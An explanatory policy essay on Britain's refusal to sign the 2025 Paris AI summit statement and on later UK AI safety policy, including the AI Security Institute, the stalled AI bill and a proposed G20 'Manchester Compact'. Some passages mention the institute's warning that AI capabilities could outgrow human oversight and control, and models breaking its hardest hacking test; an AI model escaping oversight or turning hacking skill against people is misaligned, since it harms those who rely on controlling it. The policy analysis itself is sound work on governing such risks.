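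So Starmer's government was willing to sign AI documents without the United States, even on a subject that the Americans reportedly wanted kept out of the leaders' statement. But few people noticed the two Paris documents, and the A Coruña text dealt with military uses, which the leaders' statement excluded. None was the main text of a summit where the US vice-president had just attacked regulation in front of the other leaders. A government could sign all three and still avoid a public split with Washington over the leaders' statement, which mattered most to the Americans.

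As prime minister, Burnham has since been more open about disagreeing with the US. At the UN in September 2026, he called for "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, a few hours after Trump had promised to resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. In the same speech he described Britain as "America's closest ally", and *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also announced an AI defence partnership with the US. He evidently thought the alliance could survive an argument about AI rules. Starmer, who had to decide three weeks into Trump's second term and the day after the tariff order, may have been much less sure.

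## Reactions, and what the refusal showed about Britain's AI safety policy

Most people who reacted to the refusal were more concerned with the direction of British policy than with the wording of the statement. Critics thought Britain was giving up its position as a leader on AI safety, but at least two supporters of strict safety rules hoped it was defending that position.

### How people interpreted the refusal

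Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, made one of the most widely reported criticisms on the day. In *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), its head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, said the government risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" on safe and ethical AI. He mainly wanted ministers to act against AI-generated misinformation instead of leaving technology companies to decide how to label and handle it. Disinformation was the only security risk the Paris signatories had described with any precision, so Full Fact had more reason than most organisations to regret that Britain didn't sign. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, was more guarded. The Guardian quoted her as hoping that Britain had not decided to reject global AI governance.

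In the House of Lords on 29 April, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones said that Britain had hosted the Bletchley summit and signed in Seoul, and asked whether the government was "going backwards", according to Parallel Parliament. He also asked how far anyone could now trust a future AI bill to require the openness and safety that the Paris signatories had endorsed. Lord Vallance replied that the government was "most certainly not going backwards" and cited the work of the AI Security Institute. In July the Earl of Effingham, a Conservative, called the declaration a "landmark" and named six of the countries that had signed it, including China, Japan and Canada. Clement-Jones and Effingham gave the declaration more weight than it deserved, since signing it would not have obliged the government to put anything into a bill.

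UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, told the BBC that he hoped for "more pragmatic solutions" and for continued chances to work with American partners. He also doubted that environmental responsibility could easily be reconciled with the industry's need for more energy. But Britain had joined a coalition for sustainable AI at the same summit, so UKAI was probably attributing its own view of the environmental question to the government.

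Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet took almost the opposite view in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. They were angry with the French hosts for sidelining the scientists behind the International AI Safety Report and for giving companies no slot in the programme to report on the safety promises they had made in Seoul. Britain, by contrast, was still paying for the AI Security Institute and for research through ARIA, a state agency that funds ambitious science. They wrote that this spending, together with the refusal to sign, "can be interpreted as willingness to defend the Bletchley legacy". They hoped that Britain and the EU would form a bloc on AI risk management. Their wording was tentative, and they had no inside knowledge of the decision.

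*The Paris Summit*, Torchio's (2025) commentary for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, presented the refusal as part of a wider breakdown, with international alignment on AI "cracking under the pressures of Trumpian politics". It treated the British and American refusals as a single event, but the specific objections it listed were all American. Torchio also complained that the signatories had made no substantial commitments on safety, which suggests that the summit would have disappointed her even if both countries had signed.

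The French government does not seem to have criticised Britain in public. Macron told the summit that "we need these rules for AI to move forward", but he was defending regulation in general, which Vance, not Britain, had attacked. Any irritation had passed by 2026, when Macron and Burnham worked together on the Paris Call.

The critics' argument implies that Britain would since have cut back its testing of AI models, weakened its plans for a law and lost influence abroad, while Campos and Touzet's implies the opposite.

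### The turn towards growth began before Paris

Some policies that look like consequences of the refusal were already under way. The government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025, four weeks before the summit. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped Rishi Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit, wrote the plan. The government accepted all 50 of his recommendations, including a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity by 2030 and special zones where developers could build data centres more quickly.

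The plan was mainly about economic growth, but Clifford also recommended that the government keep supporting and expanding the AI Safety Institute. Ministers therefore did not think they had to choose between promoting AI and testing it.

Other governments were also putting more emphasis on growth. In RUSI's other commentary on the summit, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that Paris was about speeding up AI and adjusting to "post-election political realities", and that the appetite for significant regulation seemed to have waned. France had already built its summit around investment. Britain's new emphasis on growth can hardly explain its refusal to sign, since many governments with the same emphasis signed.

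### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025, three days after the refusal, Peter Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study how people use AI for crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

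The institute had worked on weapons and cyberattacks from the start, so the new name exaggerated the change. The clearest loss was in work on AI's effects on society, which the founding plan had listed alongside misuse and loss of control. Anyone who counted discrimination as an AI safety problem had good reason to see the renaming as a retreat.

Ministers had probably settled most of the renaming and the changes that came with it before they went to Paris, because governments seldom reorganise a state body and agree a joint team with another department in three days. That makes the renaming less likely to have been a second gesture to Washington, although Vance had complained about "ideological bias" in AI that same week. It also gives some support to the official explanation, since a government about to rebuild its main AI body around security would plausibly have found a 70-word paragraph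 on trust and safety inadequate.

The institute also kept working on loss of control, the danger that had most clearly set Bletchley apart from Paris. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. The institute believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

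The institute also still tests how well models can hack. In December 2026, Constantin reported that two OpenAI models had broken the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours.

The institute now has more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026). The autumn budget put another £500 million into a package that covers testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The government has not said how much of that will go to the institute. So Campos and Touzet predicted British policy on testing better than the critics did.

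### The AI bill

The record on legislation is much worse. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful AI models. In late February 2025, about two weeks after the summit, the Guardian reported that ministers had intended to publish a bill before Christmas but now did not expect one before the summer. Citing three Labour sources, the Guardian linked the delay to a wish to align with the Trump administration. The bill was expected to require companies to hand over large models to the institute for testing.

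Ministers had missed their own deadline for the AI bill weeks before they refused to sign the Paris declaration, so the refusal did not start the delay. The delay and the refusal may have had the same cause. If the Guardian's sources were right about the motive, the delay is better evidence of American influence than the refusal, because the bill would have placed real duties on American companies.

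Ministers continued to promise an AI law. In April 2025 Vallance told the Lords that the government remained committed to legislation and would open a consultation later that year. He said the law would cover only the newest and most general systems, including any future superintelligence, and leave everyday uses of AI to existing regulators. Viscount Camrose, a Conservative, complained that the uncertainty was a problem for industry, and asked about the bill's scope, timing and purpose. Vallance answered only the question about scope. That July Twycross wrote that the government was clear in its "ambition to bring forward AI legislation". She wanted any proposals to encourage innovation and minimise the burden on businesses, but gave no date.

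By September 2026 backbenchers had begun to write their own bills. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced one to prohibit the development and use of superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support Sobel's bill. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had introduced it under a procedure that gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law, and such bills rarely pass without government support.

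At the Labour conference that autumn, Narayan, the minister, gave a stranger reason for not legislating. He said that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power supply and data centres to build it and because copyright law made training a frontier language model illegal. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* for the news site openDemocracy. John Buyers, a lawyer specialising in AI, thought Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material in Britain risks a civil lawsuit from the copyright owners, which is very different from a ban. Copyright law also does not stop a company from training a dangerous model in California and selling it in Britain.

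The government has nonetheless sought some powers over AI developers through a different law, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens the rules for essential services such as energy, health and water. On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to the bill on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent a repeat, and it leaves the details to later regulations and consultation with industry.

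In an UnHerd opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argued that the amendment went much further. On this reading, an AI developer based anywhere could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre relied on its model. The government could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and penalise it for refusing. Smith opposed the amendment and had an interest in making it sound sweeping, and its reach will depend largely on later regulations. But even a narrow version would give ministers some legal power over foreign AI companies, which they have said they do not want to seek through an AI bill.

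*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. The AI Security Institute is not a regulator, and the committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to models before release. Developers have no general duty to report incidents, and the government has no power to halt a release when the institute and a company disagree about the danger. The committee identified ten such gaps and recommended ways to fill all of them, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

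Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a new law on AI risks on 6 December, saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also opposed legally requiring independent testing before release, although Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called for such testing to become the norm only days earlier. Reynolds worried about losing access to frontier models, and the Guardian reported that officials had a more specific concern that the AI Security Institute might lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator.

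There is some evidence on how much a law might reduce access to AI models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the US. In the EU, which has a law on frontier models, the figure was 11%. Smith used these numbers to warn against regulation, but the gap is fairly small, and Britain's figure was more than half the EU's even without such a law. The numbers do not resolve the officials' worry, however, because they measure when customers get a model, not whether a company shows it to government testers first.

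The promise that Twycross repeated in July 2025 has lapsed in practice. Clement-Jones was right to doubt it, though the refusal in Paris does little to explain why he was right.

### Leadership without a law

Burnham has been more ambitious abroad than at home. On 30 November 2026 he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that humans must always keep control of AI. He wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for it:

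- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good and kept away from bad actors.

He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries. He credited Sunak with founding the institute and called it a "global asset". This is again the Bletchley agenda, with loss of control over AI at the centre, so it is hard to argue that Britain abandoned that agenda in February 2025.

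But the guardrails are still vague. Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies, but he did not say who would appoint them or what would happen if they found a problem. The Paris statement could easily have included the last guardrail. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. Until then, Britain's proposal falls short of the "practical clarity on global governance" that it demanded from France.

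Breese had made a broader version of this criticism on 8 October. She wrote that the government was presenting itself as a global leader on AI regulation while struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. In her view, ministers were caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harm AI was already causing.

Four days later, Narayan answered some of this in a statement to Parliament, though he did not mention her article. He told MPs that "we cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their technology. He promised better government cyber defences and a specialist team to respond when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) cause a major incident. He also covered present harms, such as deepfake fraud. Most of these measures would help Britain detect or recover from an incident, but he did not say what developers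 would have to do to prevent one.

The government has a reasonable defence. If Britain alone made testing compulsory, a company could withhold its models and lose only a medium-sized market. If all the G20 countries did so, it would have almost nowhere else to sell them. Reynolds's objection to a national law is therefore compatible with Burnham's call for a global agreement, and may support it. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, disagrees and says that Parliament can set terms for AI sold in Britain. His position also has a diplomatic advantage, because other governments may hesitate to accept compulsory checks that Britain has refused to impose on its own market.

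Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), published in October, urged Britain to help organise cooperation among middle powers, many of which had signed the Paris declaration. In December, Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), also for Chatham House, argued that Britain could use the G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but would need the US and China to join. A coalition of middle powers would be easier to assemble, but an agreement without those two governments would not cover most frontier developers, which are American or Chinese.

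Burnham seems to have accepted that he has to win over Washington. He told MPs that he was borrowing President Trump's word "guardrails" for his four points "because then we are all talking the same language".
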